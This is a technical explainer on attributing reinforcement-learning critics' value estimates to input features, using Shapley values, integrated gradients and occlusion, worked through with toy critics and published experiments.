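Let a be the output for "right, 2 miles" and b the output for "left, 10 miles". Working through the marginal formula for the first junction gives:

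- share of direction = (a − b)/4 − 0.25
- share of distance = (b − a)/4 − 0.25

If the network outputs 20 for a and 8 for b, direction gets +2.75 and distance gets −3.25. An analyst would conclude that pointing right is a very good sign, although the vehicle only sees it at the worse junction. The shares still add up to −0.5, so checking completeness would not reveal the problem. A network could be exactly right in every state the agent visits and still receive these attributions.

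Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, tested how often this kind of error leads to wrong explanations. They generated datasets of 10,000 points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, every feature was a noisy reading of the same hidden bit, so the features were all near 0 or all near 1. In the remaining 1%, the first five features were near the opposite value from the other 15. Those five features were therefore the known correct explanation of why such a point was an outlier. A standard outlier detector classified every point correctly.

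An explanation counted as wrong if the five features did not receive the five largest Shapley values. Marginal replacement was wrong for a quarter of the outliers when there was almost no noise and for two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional replacement made far fewer errors at every noise level. Marginal replacement did worse because it mixes features from different points, which breaks the correlations between them. This creates new outliers, and the detector's alarms for these are averaged into the explanation.

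An outlier detector is an especially hard test for marginal replacement, because its output depends on the correlations between features that the replacement destroys. A critic's output might change less, so the error rates should not be applied unchanged to value estimates. The same problem affects critics, though, because a neural network's output is unreliable on inputs unlike its training data, whatever it was trained to estimate.

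Frye and colleagues also showed that marginal replacement can hide a dependence. They trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the person's sex. The two networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. Marginal replacement gave sex a share of zero in the new network, while conditional replacement gave similar attributions for both networks. Presumably the new network had learned to use other features that correlate with sex.

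The zero attribution correctly describes the network's use of that one input, but it would badly mislead someone who wanted to know whether the predictions still differ between men and women. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls the disagreement over such cases the "indirect influence" debate. Some researchers think a method should pick up influence through correlated features, while others find it paradoxical to credit an input that cannot change the output. The paper concludes that both options have serious problems.

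Beechey and colleagues favor conditional replacement for reinforcement learning. They argue that the change in an agent's output means nothing if one of the two states is undefined. They also doubt that guaranteeing zero attribution to unused inputs matters much in practice, since a neural network tends to use every input at least a little. *ReShap* uses conditional replacement too when attributing an agent's policy, because hiding features naively can produce states unlike any in training.

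However, conditional replacement has a drawback. Frye and colleagues also found that as a model becomes more accurate, its conditional attributions approach a description of the data. They checked this with a model that predicted LSD use from ten yes-or-no features about other drugs. They trained 1,024 separate models, one for each subset of the features, and measured how much accuracy each feature added on average. These averages agreed with the conditional attributions of the original model.

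Two accurate critics therefore get the same conditional attributions even if one uses only the direction on the sign and the other uses only the distance. The attributions show which features of the situation go with a high return under this policy, but they cannot show which of two correlated inputs the network uses.

The better choice therefore depends on what the analyst wants to know. If an engineer worries that the vehicle's distance reader will fail, marginal replacement is useful because it tests the critic's output on combinations such as "right, 2 miles", which a broken reader will produce. If the engineer wants to know what makes one junction more promising than another, those combinations are irrelevant and only add error.

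One attempt at a compromise, *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022), multiplies the model's output by the probability of the input before dividing it among the features, so an impossible sign contributes nothing. A feature is guaranteed a zero attribution only if neither the model nor the probability depends on it. But the attributions add up to a difference in output times probability, which is awkward for value estimates. If the vehicle were at the first junction 90% of the time, the product there would be 8 × 0.9 = 7.2, compared with 9 × 0.1 = 0.9 at the second. Measured against the second junction, the first would get a total of +6.3 despite its lower value, because it is more common.

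### Causal replacement, and a robot that moves a lever

Neither kind of replacement takes account of which features cause which. A robot's joint angles determine where its hand is, but changing the number in the hand-position input does not move the joints. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) introduced a third option, which imagines setting the known features in the world and letting the consequences reach the unknown ones:

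v(C) = the average of V when someone sets the features in C to their values in s

Janzing and colleagues also describe their approach as an intervention, but they intervene on the program's inputs, where changing one does not change the others. The term "interventional" is therefore ambiguous. Sarpong and Commey use it for marginal replacement, while *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses it for causal replacement.

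A small example separates the three. Suppose that a robot's joint angle fully determines the distance from its hand to a target, and that the robot is equally often in a position worth 8 and one worth 9. These are the attributions for the position worth 8, first for a critic that uses only the distance and then for one that uses only the joint angle:

| | Distance-only critic: joint | Distance-only critic: distance | Joint-only critic: joint | Joint-only critic: distance |
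|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Causal | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.5 | 0 |

Causal replacement gives the joint a share of the attribution even if the critic does not use it directly, because moving the joint changes the distance, which the critic does use. If the critic uses only the joint, the distance gets no share. This seems a sensible compromise, but the analyst must know the causal order.

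Remman, Strümke and Lekkas (2021), in *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation*, compared marginal and causal Shapley values on a real robot arm that moves a lever from one angle to another. They trained the agent with DDPG, an actor-critic method for continuous control, and explained the actor's four outputs (three joint movements and the gripper) rather than the critic's estimate. The eight inputs are three joint angles, the opening of the gripper, the horizontal and vertical distances from the hand to the lever, and the lever's current and target angles. They ran 15 test episodes on the arm and explained three moments, in which the robot was pushing, grasping and pulling the lever.

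Marginal replacement attributed more to the two distances, while causal replacement generally attributed more to the joint angles. While the robot was pulling, the distances made up more than half of the total size of the marginal attributions for three of the four outputs. The researchers found the causal version closer to human intuition, since the agent controls the joints directly and can hardly do so without knowing where they are.

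This evidence is weak because the intuition and the attributions come from the same assumption. The researchers had put the joint angles ahead of the distances in the causal order, which they say is why the joints got more credit. At the moment of grasping, causal replacement also ranked the lever's current angle lowest overall, which they call curious because the lever's position should matter a great deal for grasping it. They suspect that the method gave some of the lever angle's credit to features earlier in the order.

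The software required every feature to have a place in the order, even the target angle, which has no causal link to the others. It also required the researchers to declare that the joints affect the gripper opening, which is not necessarily true. Both methods gave the target angle about the same attribution, so its arbitrary place in the order seems to have done little harm.

### Feeding both kinds of attribution into training

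If researchers disagree about which attributions are right, one test is to use both kinds and see which helps more. *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2026) introduces RSA2C, an agent that makes this comparison possible. During training, RSA2C computes Shapley values of its own critic and uses them to determine which state features should matter most to the actor.

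The actor and critics are kernel models instead of neural networks. Such a model stores a limited set of past states and calculates its output for a new state from how similar it is to each of them. RSA2C has one critic for the value of a state and another for the advantage of an action. Each round of training works as follows:

1. The agent acts in the environment with its current policy.
2. The method calculates the Shapley value of each state feature in the value critic's estimate.
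3. It turns these into non-negative weights w, with a small minimum so that no feature drops out.
4. The actor and the advantage critic use the weights to measure how similar two states are: exp(−½ Σ wᵢ (sᵢ − s′ᵢ)²).
5. The actor and both critics update.

If a feature has a small weight, two states that differ only in that feature count as nearly identical, and the actor outputs nearly the same action for both. The value critic does not use the weights, because if it did, errors in its attributions could feed back into its estimates.

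Kernel models have a further advantage here. The averages over unknown features have a closed formula, so the method does not need to sample substitute states. One variant, RSA2C-KME, uses marginal replacement, and the other, RSA2C-CME, uses conditional replacement. (The paper's abstract has these labels the wrong way round, but its equations are clear.)

Both variants were tested on three simulated tasks: swinging up a pendulum, walking on two legs, and walking with a four-legged "ant" that has 105 inputs. The experiments also included a version with equal weights for all features, a version without Shapley weights, and two standard deep-learning agents, PPO and soft actor-critic. These are the average returns and standard deviations on the first two tasks over 10 random seeds. "Noisy" means that the state readings include random noise with a variance of 0.01. Higher is better, so −140 beats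 −700.

| Agent | Pendulum | Pendulum, noisy | Two-legged walker | Walker, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal weights | −140 ± 26 | −153 ± 40 | 279 ± 7 | 273 ± 10 |
| Conditional weights | −142 ± 27 | −155 ± 40 | 276 ± 13 | 269 ± 8 |
| Equal weights | −693 ± 335 | −762 ± 368 | 265 ± 30 | 264 ± 13 |
| No Shapley weights | −719 ± 69 | −785 ± 160 | 264 ± 17 | 253 ± 4 |
| Soft actor-critic | −161 ± 41 | −155 ± 45 | 314 ± 2 | 252 ± 82 |
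| PPO | −205 ± 85 | −272 ± 198 | 202 ± 34 | 122 ± 40 |

On the pendulum, weights from Shapley values did far better than equal weights. On the walker the gain was about 10 to 15 points, and soft actor-critic did better than either variant unless there was noise. On the ant there was no clear gain. All the kernel agents levelled off at a return of about 950 to 980, while soft actor-critic reached about 3,764. The researchers attribute this to the limited capacity of their kernel models.

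The choice between marginal and conditional replacement hardly affected the returns, which differed by at most four points in the table, well within the spread between runs. The marginal variant needed less computation and finished learning sooner on every task, taking 508 seconds on the ant, for example, against 876 for the conditional variant. The conditional variant had a slightly smoother learning curve on the pendulum.

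Marginal and conditional replacement gave quite different attributions. The pendulum's state consists of the cosine and sine of its angle and its speed of rotation. Late in training, marginal replacement ranked the cosine first, then the sine, then the speed. Conditional replacement spread the credit more evenly, with the sine and cosine both ahead of the speed. On the walker, the marginal attributions were close to zero except for a few features such as the body's velocity, while the conditional ones were spread over the joints, the posture and the legs' contact with the ground.

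The researchers interpreted the pendulum attributions as consistent with the physics of the task, and the conditional ones as richer. But the marginal attributions depend partly on impossible states. The squares of an angle's sine and cosine always add up to 1, and marginal replacement can combine a cosine near 1 with a sine near 1. Two sets of attributions that disagree about which inputs matter led to agents that perform equally well, so the returns don't show which set describes the critic correctly.

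## Gradients and integrated gradients on a critic

The gradient of V with respect to input i, ∂V/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which the critic's estimate changes when that input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Computing it takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training uses, whereas Shapley values require the critic's output for many states with some inputs hidden.

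### The plain gradient

Gradient maps of game-playing agents go back to Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent is a deep Q-network whose last layers split into two streams, one for the value of the state and one for the advantages of the actions:

Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a) − (average of A over all actions)

To see what each stream responds to, they computed the absolute value of its gradient with respect to each pixel and overlaid the result on the game frame in red, producing a *saliency map*.

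"Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning" shows two moments from the racing game Enduro. In the first, no cars are in front of the agent. The value stream's gradient is large along the road, especially at the horizon where new cars appear, and also at the score. The advantage stream's gradient is small, presumably because steering makes little difference on an empty road. In the second moment, a car is directly in front, and the advantage stream also responds strongly.

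The maps make sense, but they cover only two frames from one game, and nobody intervened on the pixels to check them. Taking absolute values also discards the sign, so the maps can't show whether a car on the horizon raises or lowers the estimate.

Separating the streams matters because a gradient map of a single Q-value probably shows mostly what makes the state good, and very little about why the agent prefers that action. In Seaquest, for example, Wang and colleagues found that the average state value was about 15, while the best and second-best actions differed by only about 0.04.

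Reading gradients as shares of the value fails for both toy critics. For the "both needed" critic, V = 10 × key × door, the gradient for the key is 10 × door, which is 10 in the state being explained. The gradient for the door is also 10, so the two sum to 20, twice the value of the state. For the "either suffices" critic, closing one exit slightly changes nothing because the other is fully open, so both gradients are 0.

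All four numbers are correct as slopes. Lowering the key input to 0.9 would lower the first estimate by 1, and closing exit A by a tenth would leave the second estimate at 10. But someone who read the zeros as importance would conclude that the exits don't matter, even though all of the state's value comes from having an open exit.

The zeros are an example of *saturation*, where the output has flattened out near the input. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016) tested for saturation in a large image classifier by gradually brightening 30 random photographs from black to normal. The score of the winning label levelled off in every case, at about a fifth of full brightness for most images. In a photograph of a camera, most of the pixels with large gradients were above the camera or to its left. Blacking out those areas raised the score slightly, from 0.994 to 0.997,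 so they were not necessary for the classification.

Critics probably saturate as well. Many games have a maximum return, and an agent that has almost won can't expect much more.

### Adding up gradients along a path

The gradient at the input state does not reflect how the critic's output changes between a baseline and that state. *Integrated gradients* accounts for these changes by integrating the gradient along the whole path from the baseline to the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the standard form of the method.

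Let x be the input to explain and x′ the baseline. The method moves along the straight line between them, where α runs from 0 to 1:

x(α) = x′ + α(x − x′)

The attribution of feature i is the average slope along this line, multiplied by the distance that the feature travels:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂V/∂xᵢ at x(α) dα

Completeness follows in three steps:

1. Along the line, V depends only on α. By the chain rule, its rate of change is dV/dα = Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂V/∂xᵢ, with one term for each feature.
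2. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating dV/dα from 0 to 1 gives V(x) − V(x′).
3. Integrating the sum term by term gives IG₁ + IG₂ + … + IGₙ, so the attributions add up to V(x) − V(x′).

The network may have kinks, as most modern networks do, provided that its output has no jumps.

These are the gradients for each input of the toy critics at four points on the line, and their average over the whole line:

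| Point on the line | "Both needed" | "Either suffices" |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0 (baseline) | 0 | 10 |
| α = 0.25 | 2.5 | 10 |
| α = 0.75 | 7.5 | 0 |
| α = 1 (state to explain) | 10 | 0 |
| **Average over the line** | **5** | **5** |

Each input changes by 1, so integrated gradients gives 5 and 5 for both critics, the same as the Shapley values. It corrects the double counting and the zeros, but its attributions no longer distinguish the two critics.

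For a real network there is no formula for the integral, so the software takes m points along the line and averages the gradients there:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σ ∂V/∂xᵢ at x(k/m), for k = 1 to m

With m = 20, this gives 5.25 for each input of the "both needed" critic, so the total is 10.5 instead of 10, an error of 5%. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5%. They recommend comparing the total with V(x) − V(x′) and adding points if the two differ too much. This check is informative because integrated gradients doesn't adjust the attributions to correct the total, whereas FastSVERL divides any missing amount among the features.

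### The link with Shapley values

Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree on the toy critics because both add up changes in the critic's output along paths from a baseline to the input. With a fixed baseline, the Shapley value averages over n! paths, one for each ordering of the features, and each path moves one feature at a time from its baseline value to its input value. Integrated gradients uses a single path on which all features move together.

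The diagonal path comes from a rule in economics for dividing the cost of a project, which Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974. Suppose we cut each feature into a thousand equal slices and treat every slice as a separate player. In a random ordering of the slices, about half of each feature's slices will have arrived when half of all the slices have. As the slices get thinner, nearly every ordering stays close to the diagonal, and the sum of the Shapley values of a feature's slices approaches its integrated gradient.

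Integrated gradients and Shapley values can still disagree. Suppose a critic's estimate is min(fuel, food), the baseline is 0 for both, and the current state has 1 unit of fuel and 3 of food. Along the diagonal path there is always less fuel than food, so the gradient for food is always 0 and fuel gets the whole value of 1. In the Shapley calculation, whichever supply is added second raises the estimate from 0 to 1, so each gets 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues give this function as an example and consider the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective. Fuel is the scarcer supply, but the state would also be worthless without food.

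Integrated gradients takes much less computation than Shapley values on large inputs. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so a single Shapley ordering takes 10,000 calls to the network. Integrated gradients takes a few hundred at most for the whole image.

The drawback is that the result depends on the critic's output between real states. A third toy critic, V = 10 × key² × door, gives the same output as the "both needed" critic whenever each input is 0 or 1, which is always the case in the game. The Shapley values are therefore still 5 and 5, but the average slope along the diagonal is now 6.67 for the key and 3.33 for the door. The two critics agree in every state the agent could reach, yet they get different attributions because their outputs differ at fractional inputs, such as half a key.

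### Choosing a baseline for a value function

Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that contains no signal and for which the model's output is near zero. For an object classifier, a black image meets both conditions because it shows no objects and the score for any given label is close to zero. Both conditions cause problems for a critic.

An all-zero input can be a highly informative state. For the pole-balancing agent, it is nearly the best one. A black screen is not neutral either for an agent that plays from pixels. It may never occur in the game, in which case training does not determine the critic's output for it.

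An output near zero has no fixed meaning either, because the zero point of a value function depends on how the designer wrote the reward. If the designer gives the pole-balancing agent a reward of 1 for every step until the pole falls, with γ = 0.99, a perfectly balanced pole is worth 100 and a pole about to fall is worth almost 0. If the designer instead gives no reward for balancing and −1 for a fall, the balanced pole is worth 0 and the falling one almost −1. The two schemes rank all policies in the same order, so the same behaviour is optimal under both. But a search for a state with a value near zero finds a falling pole under the first scheme and a balanced one under the second.

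A better option is to choose the baseline that gives the comparison the analyst cares about, whatever value the critic assigns to it. The previous state is a natural baseline for explaining a sudden jump in the estimate, because the attributions then add up to the size of the jump.

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) reviews extensions of integrated gradients, including Expected Gradients, which averages over many baselines drawn from the data. If the baselines are states that the agent visits, the attributions add up to V(s) minus the average estimate, as in the Shapley calculations. In Gridworld-A, a critic that computes V = 7 + y gives the correct value for every square. For a square in the bottom row, averaging over the four baselines gives −0.5 to the y-coordinate and 0 to the x-coordinate, the same as before.

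Myana and colleagues, writing in November 2026, still describe a black-image baseline as standard practice for image classifiers. They also point out that changes too small for a person to see can drastically alter an integrated-gradients map while the prediction stays the same. Their proposed fix, which changes how the method weights gradients along the path, made the maps far more stable on image classifiers, but they did not test it on value estimates.

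### Dividing a team's Q-value

Reinforcement learning can also supply the baseline and the path, as it did in an earlier method for training teams of agents. Each agent sees only its own surroundings, but all of them receive one shared reward, which makes it hard to decide how much credit each deserves.

Yang, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *Q-value Path Decomposition for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, gave the credit out with integrated gradients. During training, a central critic takes in the observations and actions of all the agents and estimates one joint Q-value. The method, QPD, then works as follows:

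1. It takes the complete episode that the team played, from the present moment to the end.
2. It uses the final state as the baseline. The joint Q-value there should be 0, since no reward remains.
3. It joins each state and action to the next with a straight line and calculates integrated gradients along every segment.
4. It adds up the attributions of everything that belongs to one agent (its observations and its action) over all the segments.
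5. The total becomes the training target for that agent's own Q-network, which the agent uses to act.

Summing the changes over successive segments leaves only the values at the two ends, so the agents' shares add up to the joint Q-value. Yang and colleagues argue that the recorded episode reflects how a state's features actually change, while a straight line to an all-zero input does not.

They tested QPD on battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, where each agent controls one unit. These are the median percentages of battles won, with QPD's median taken over 12 training runs. COMA, QMIX and QTRAN are other methods of dividing credit, and the COMA and QMIX results come from an earlier benchmark paper.

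| Battle | Agents learning independently | COMA | QMIX | QTRAN | QPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Marines a side | 100 | 91 | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| 8 Marines a side | 91 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| 2 Stalkers and 3 Zealots a side | 39 | 66 | 100 | 77 | 95 |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots a side | 0 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 85 |
| The same plus a Colossus a side | 7 | 30 | 89 | 31 | 92 |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots against 3 and 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

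QPD was slightly worse than QMIX on the three easiest battles and far better on the fourth. When only one or two gradient steps per segment were used to approximate the integral, training was unstable and the team won less often. Five steps did about as well as 10 or 25.

The win rates show that the shares are useful training targets. They are weaker evidence that the shares describe the critic well, partly because QPD also used a critic designed for teams with different types of unit.

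Integrating along the recorded path gives no credit to a feature that stays the same until the end of the episode, however much the estimate depends on it. Suppose an agent with the "both needed" critic keeps its key to the end, and the episode finishes after it passes through the door. Only the door input changes along the path, so the door gets all 10 points and the key gets 0.

### From pixels to hidden features

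An attribution for a single pixel is hard to interpret even when it is correct. Knowing that the pixel in row 31 and column 40 contributed 0.002 to the estimate is less useful than knowing how much the coin, the wall and the enemy each contributed.

Integrated gradients can produce something close to this, because it works on any layer of the network. Split the critic into two parts, so that V(x) = F(a). Here a is the list of activations in some hidden layer, which the first part of the network computes from the image, and F is the rest of the network. The share of activation j, with all activations at 0 as the baseline, is

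aⱼ × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂aⱼ at αa dα

and the shares add up to V(x) − F(0). For this to work, the layer must carry everything that the output depends on. If some connections skip past it, F is no longer a function of a alone.

In an image-processing network, a hidden layer has a grid of positions with a set of *channels* at each one, and each channel responds to a certain kind of pattern. Summing the shares over channels gives a map of where the credit goes, and summing them over positions gives the credit for each kind of pattern. Researchers often group channels that tend to receive credit together, then look at the game frames where each group is most active and give it a name such as "coin". They studied the CoinRun agent this way. The all-zero baseline worked reasonably well in that network because F(0) was of the same order as the average value estimate.

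Integrated gradients satisfies *implementation invariance* on the input but not on a hidden layer. Sundararajan and colleagues use this term for the requirement that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions. Consider the critic V = 10 × min(key, door), which matches the "both needed" critic on real states. One network might compute it with a single hidden unit, min(key, door), which gets a share of 10. Another might use two hidden units, key + door and max(key, door), and subtract ten times the second from ten times the first. The outputs are identical because the sum of two numbers minus the larger one is the smaller one, but the two units get shares of 20 and −10.

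A negative share for a hidden feature therefore does not necessarily mean that the agent is worse off when the feature is present. Something similar happens with ordinary inputs. Suppose a speed sensor drifts and a second gauge measures only the drift. A good critic subtracts the gauge's reading from the sensor's, so the gauge gets a share even though the drift has nothing to do with how good the state is. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization*, gradients, integrated gradients and SHAP all give credit to such *suppressor variables*. The share accurately describes the critic's calculation and is misleading only when someone takes it as a description of what brings reward.

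### Testing hidden-feature attributions by steering

A researcher can directly test an attribution to a hidden feature by changing the feature and measuring what happens. Xie and Al-Moubayed did this in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (October 2026), using a small language model, GPT-2 Small, instead of a critic. Their 32,768 features came from a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once.

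The researchers trained two classifiers to predict from these features whether a sentence from a film review was positive. They used SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input (the slope at the input multiplied by the distance from the baseline) to attribute the classifiers' outputs to the features. Then they *steered* the language model by increasing one feature at a time, and measured how much this shifted its preference between "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word.

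The table gives rank correlations between attributions and steering effects for 116 features, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. "Importance" ignores the sign of the effect, and "direction" includes it.

| Classifier | Attribution method | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | All three (identical here) | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Small neural network | SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Small neural network | Integrated gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
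| Small neural network | Gradient × input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

The attributions were modestly able to identify features with large effects, but essentially unable to show which way a feature would push the model, as none of the correlations for direction differed reliably from zero. On the neural-network classifier, the three methods agreed with each other much better, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them is right.

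However, the result for direction is weaker evidence against the attributions than it looks. The attributions explain the classifiers, while the steering effects are on GPT-2, which may use the features differently. The scores in the table are also averages over many sentences. For the linear classifier, a feature's average score is its weight multiplied by the difference between its mean in the test sentences and its mean in the background sentences. Both sets come from the same collection of reviews, so the size and sign of this difference are mostly due to chance. The same cancellation makes a critic's attributions average to zero over the visited states. The weights alone had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction of the effects.

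When the researchers switched features off one at a time, attributions for individual sentences did better than averages, but their correlation with the direction of the effect was still weak. Among active features, it was 0.14 for the linear classifier and 0.09 for the neural network, compared with −0.31 and −0.44 for the averages.

In another test, the researchers edited sentences so that they knew what changed the sentiment. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, the attributions identified the affected features with a score of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted the word that carried the sentiment, the score was only 0.52.

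A similar test on a critic would be easier to interpret, because the value estimate could be both the number the attributions explain and the number the steering changes.

### What complete attributions cannot guarantee

Some of these failures would occur even without experimental noise. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for any moderately rich class of models, including neural networks, a complete and linear attribution method can do no better than random guessing for inferring how the model behaves. Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear.

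A critic with one important input shows how this can happen. Let *speed* be a vehicle's speed, scaled so that 0 is stationary and 1 is its current speed, and compare two critics:

- V₁ = 10 × speed
- V₂ = 10 × speed + 20 × speed × (1 − speed)

V₁ and V₂ both output 0 for a stationary vehicle and 10 at the current speed. With the stationary vehicle as the baseline, every method that satisfies completeness therefore attributes 10 to speed for both critics. If the vehicle speeds up by a tenth, V₁ rises to 11 and V₂ falls to 8.8. Slowing to three quarters of the current speed would maximize V₂, but the attribution doesn't show this.

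The same construction works with any number of inputs. The extra term in V₂ is zero at both the baseline and the current state, so its attribution is zero under both integrated gradients and Shapley values with this baseline. Because both methods are linear in the critic, adding the term to any critic leaves all the attributions unchanged, even though it can reverse the critic's response to a change in speed.

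The theorem shows only that attributions can fail in this way. If a critic is nearly linear between the baseline and the state, a positive share for an input that has increased means that increasing it further will probably raise the estimate. But the attribution doesn't show whether the critic is nearly linear. For very small changes, the plain gradient is more reliable because it is the local slope by definition. It is 10 for V₁ and −10 for V₂.

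Bilodeau and colleagues apply their results to tasks such as predicting how a model responds to small changes, checking whether it relies on irrelevant features, and advising someone how to change an unwanted decision.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear, meaning that they carry the same information. Here "complete" means that the ranking orders every pair of features, not that their shares add up to a total. The order of two collinear features is effectively random. The paper proposes averaging SHAP values over an ensemble of models, which would probably split the credit for the road sign between direction and distance. But the average describes the ensemble, and an engineer approving one particular vehicle needs to know which input its own critic uses.

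Bilodeau and colleagues instead recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model repeatedly on changed inputs to find out. To learn whether the estimate would fall if the vehicle sped up, an engineer can raise the speed input and see how the output changes. With four inputs, trying each one slightly higher and slightly lower takes eight runs of the critic, fewer than integrated gradients usually needs. The changed inputs still have to be states that could occur, or the answers will be as unreliable as those from marginal replacement. For an agent in a simulator, the engineer can often avoid this problem by changing the simulated world and letting the simulator produce the matching observation.

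## Covering part of what the agent sees

Raising and lowering one input at a time works for a critic with four inputs, but it is much less useful for an agent that plays from the screen, because changing a single pixel rarely changes the estimate much. Occlusion instead covers a whole patch of the screen.

### Blurring one patch at a time

The best-known version for game-playing agents comes from Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. Their agents learned with A3C, so a single network outputs both the policy and the value estimate. At each step the network receives one grey frame of 80 by 80 pixels, and an internal memory carries information over from earlier frames. To map the value estimate for a frame, the method works as follows:

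1. Run the network on the frame and record the estimate, V.
2. Make a blurred copy of the whole frame.
3. Pick a point and blend the blurred copy into the original around it, using new frame = frame × (1 − M) + blurred copy × M. The weight M is largest at the chosen point and fades out over roughly ten pixels.
4. Run the network on the new frame, with its memory of earlier frames unchanged, and record the new estimate, V′.
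5. Give the point a score of ½ (V − V′)².
6. Repeat for every fifth pixel across and down, then stretch the grid of scores to the size of the screen.

A frame has 16 × 16 = 256 such points, so one map takes 256 extra runs of the network, compared with one forward and backward pass for a gradient map.

The same blurred frames also give a separate map for the actor. Each score in this map is half the sum of the squared changes in the numbers that the network turns into action probabilities. Greydanus and colleagues draw the critic's map in red and the actor's in blue on the same picture.

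Blurring a patch changes the frame less than painting it grey. A grey square adds edges and a colour that the original frame did not have, and the network may react to those. Blurring the ball in Pong mostly makes its position less certain. However, blurring still produces frames that would never occur in the game, which is also a concern with marginal replacement for Shapley values.

Blurring also cannot show whether a patch of uniform colour matters, because the patch looks the same afterwards and always scores 0. If the value estimate is high because a corridor has no enemy in it, the empty corridor will not appear on the map.

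### The critic's map beside the actor's

Greydanus and colleagues made maps for whole episodes of Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout, in which their agents far exceeded human scores. The regions that mattered most to the actor generally differed greatly from those that mattered to the critic.

In Space Invaders, the actor's map highlighted a particular alien before the agent fired, while the critic's map still highlighted an alien that the agent had just destroyed. Once the agent fired at the new target, the critic's map highlighted it too. Greydanus and colleagues interpreted this as the critic anticipating the reward.

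In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Strong agents dig a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball bounces around above it, destroying many bricks quickly. In one episode the critic's map was almost empty, but 20 frames later it was bright at the far left of the wall, and it stayed bright there for the next 70 frames. The researchers also mapped versions of the agent saved every ten million training frames. The critic's map was unfocused at the start and ended up concentrated on the upper left corner, while the actor's map settled on the ball and the paddle.

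This division of labour makes sense. The critic has to estimate future points, and a nearly finished tunnel is likely to bring many over the next few seconds. The paddle's next move depends instead on where the ball is now.

The method also passed one check with a known answer. Greydanus and colleagues trained agents to copy an expert's moves and added a row of "hint pixels" to each frame. These pixels revealed the expert's choice to some agents and were random for the control agents. Both kinds of agent reached human-level scores and looked alike in play, but their maps differed clearly in all three games. After watching plain videos, 15 of 31 surveyed students judged the agent that relied on hints to be more robust, and 11 chose the control agent. After seeing the maps, 8 chose the agent that relied on hints and 18 chose the control agent.

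Because these agents learned by imitation, the check supports the maps of action choices but provides little evidence about maps of a value estimate. It was also an easy case, because the cue was always in the same place and had no other purpose.

### The missing sign

Suppose the critic's estimate is 8, and blurring an alien lowers it to 6. The score is ½ × 2² = 2. If blurring the alien instead raises the estimate to 10, the score is again 2. The map therefore shows the alien as equally red whether it raised the estimate, perhaps because it was an easy target, or lowered it because it was a threat.

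The reading of the Space Invaders map therefore goes beyond the evidence. The critic's map shows that the alien affected the estimate. Concluding that the critic was anticipating a reward also requires knowing that the alien raised the estimate, and the squared score does not preserve that information.

Squaring makes sense for the actor, which has several outputs that may move in different directions. The critic has only one output, so an analyst can report the signed difference V − V′. This would also keep scores proportional to the changes, whereas squaring gives a change of 2 four times the score of a change of 1.

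### Causes that vanish

The toy critics show a problem that keeping the sign does not solve. "Covering" an input here means setting it to its baseline value of 0. The table shows how far the estimate then falls from 10.

| | "Both needed" | "Either suffices" |
|---|---|---|
| Cover one input | 10 | 0 |
| Cover the other input | 10 | 0 |
| Cover both inputs | 10 | 10 |
| Shapley value of each input | 5 | 5 |

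The scores for single inputs add up to 20 for the "both needed" critic and to 0 for the "either suffices" critic, whose value stays the same when only one exit is covered.

Occlusion and Shapley values differ here because occlusion measures only what a feature adds when it becomes known after all the others. This contribution is always 0 for an open exit.

The plain gradient gave the same four numbers for these critics, but gradients and removal can differ. For the third toy critic, V = 10 × key² × door, the gradient for the key is 20, while removing the key lowers the estimate by 10. Removal compares the estimates with and without the key, so it does not depend on how steep the critic is in between.

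The obvious way to detect redundant information is to cover patches in pairs. With 256 patches there are 32,640 pairs, which is a lot of computation for a single frame, and pairs are not enough if three things carry the same information. Someone who already suspects that two particular objects carry the same information can cover both at once, which takes one extra run.

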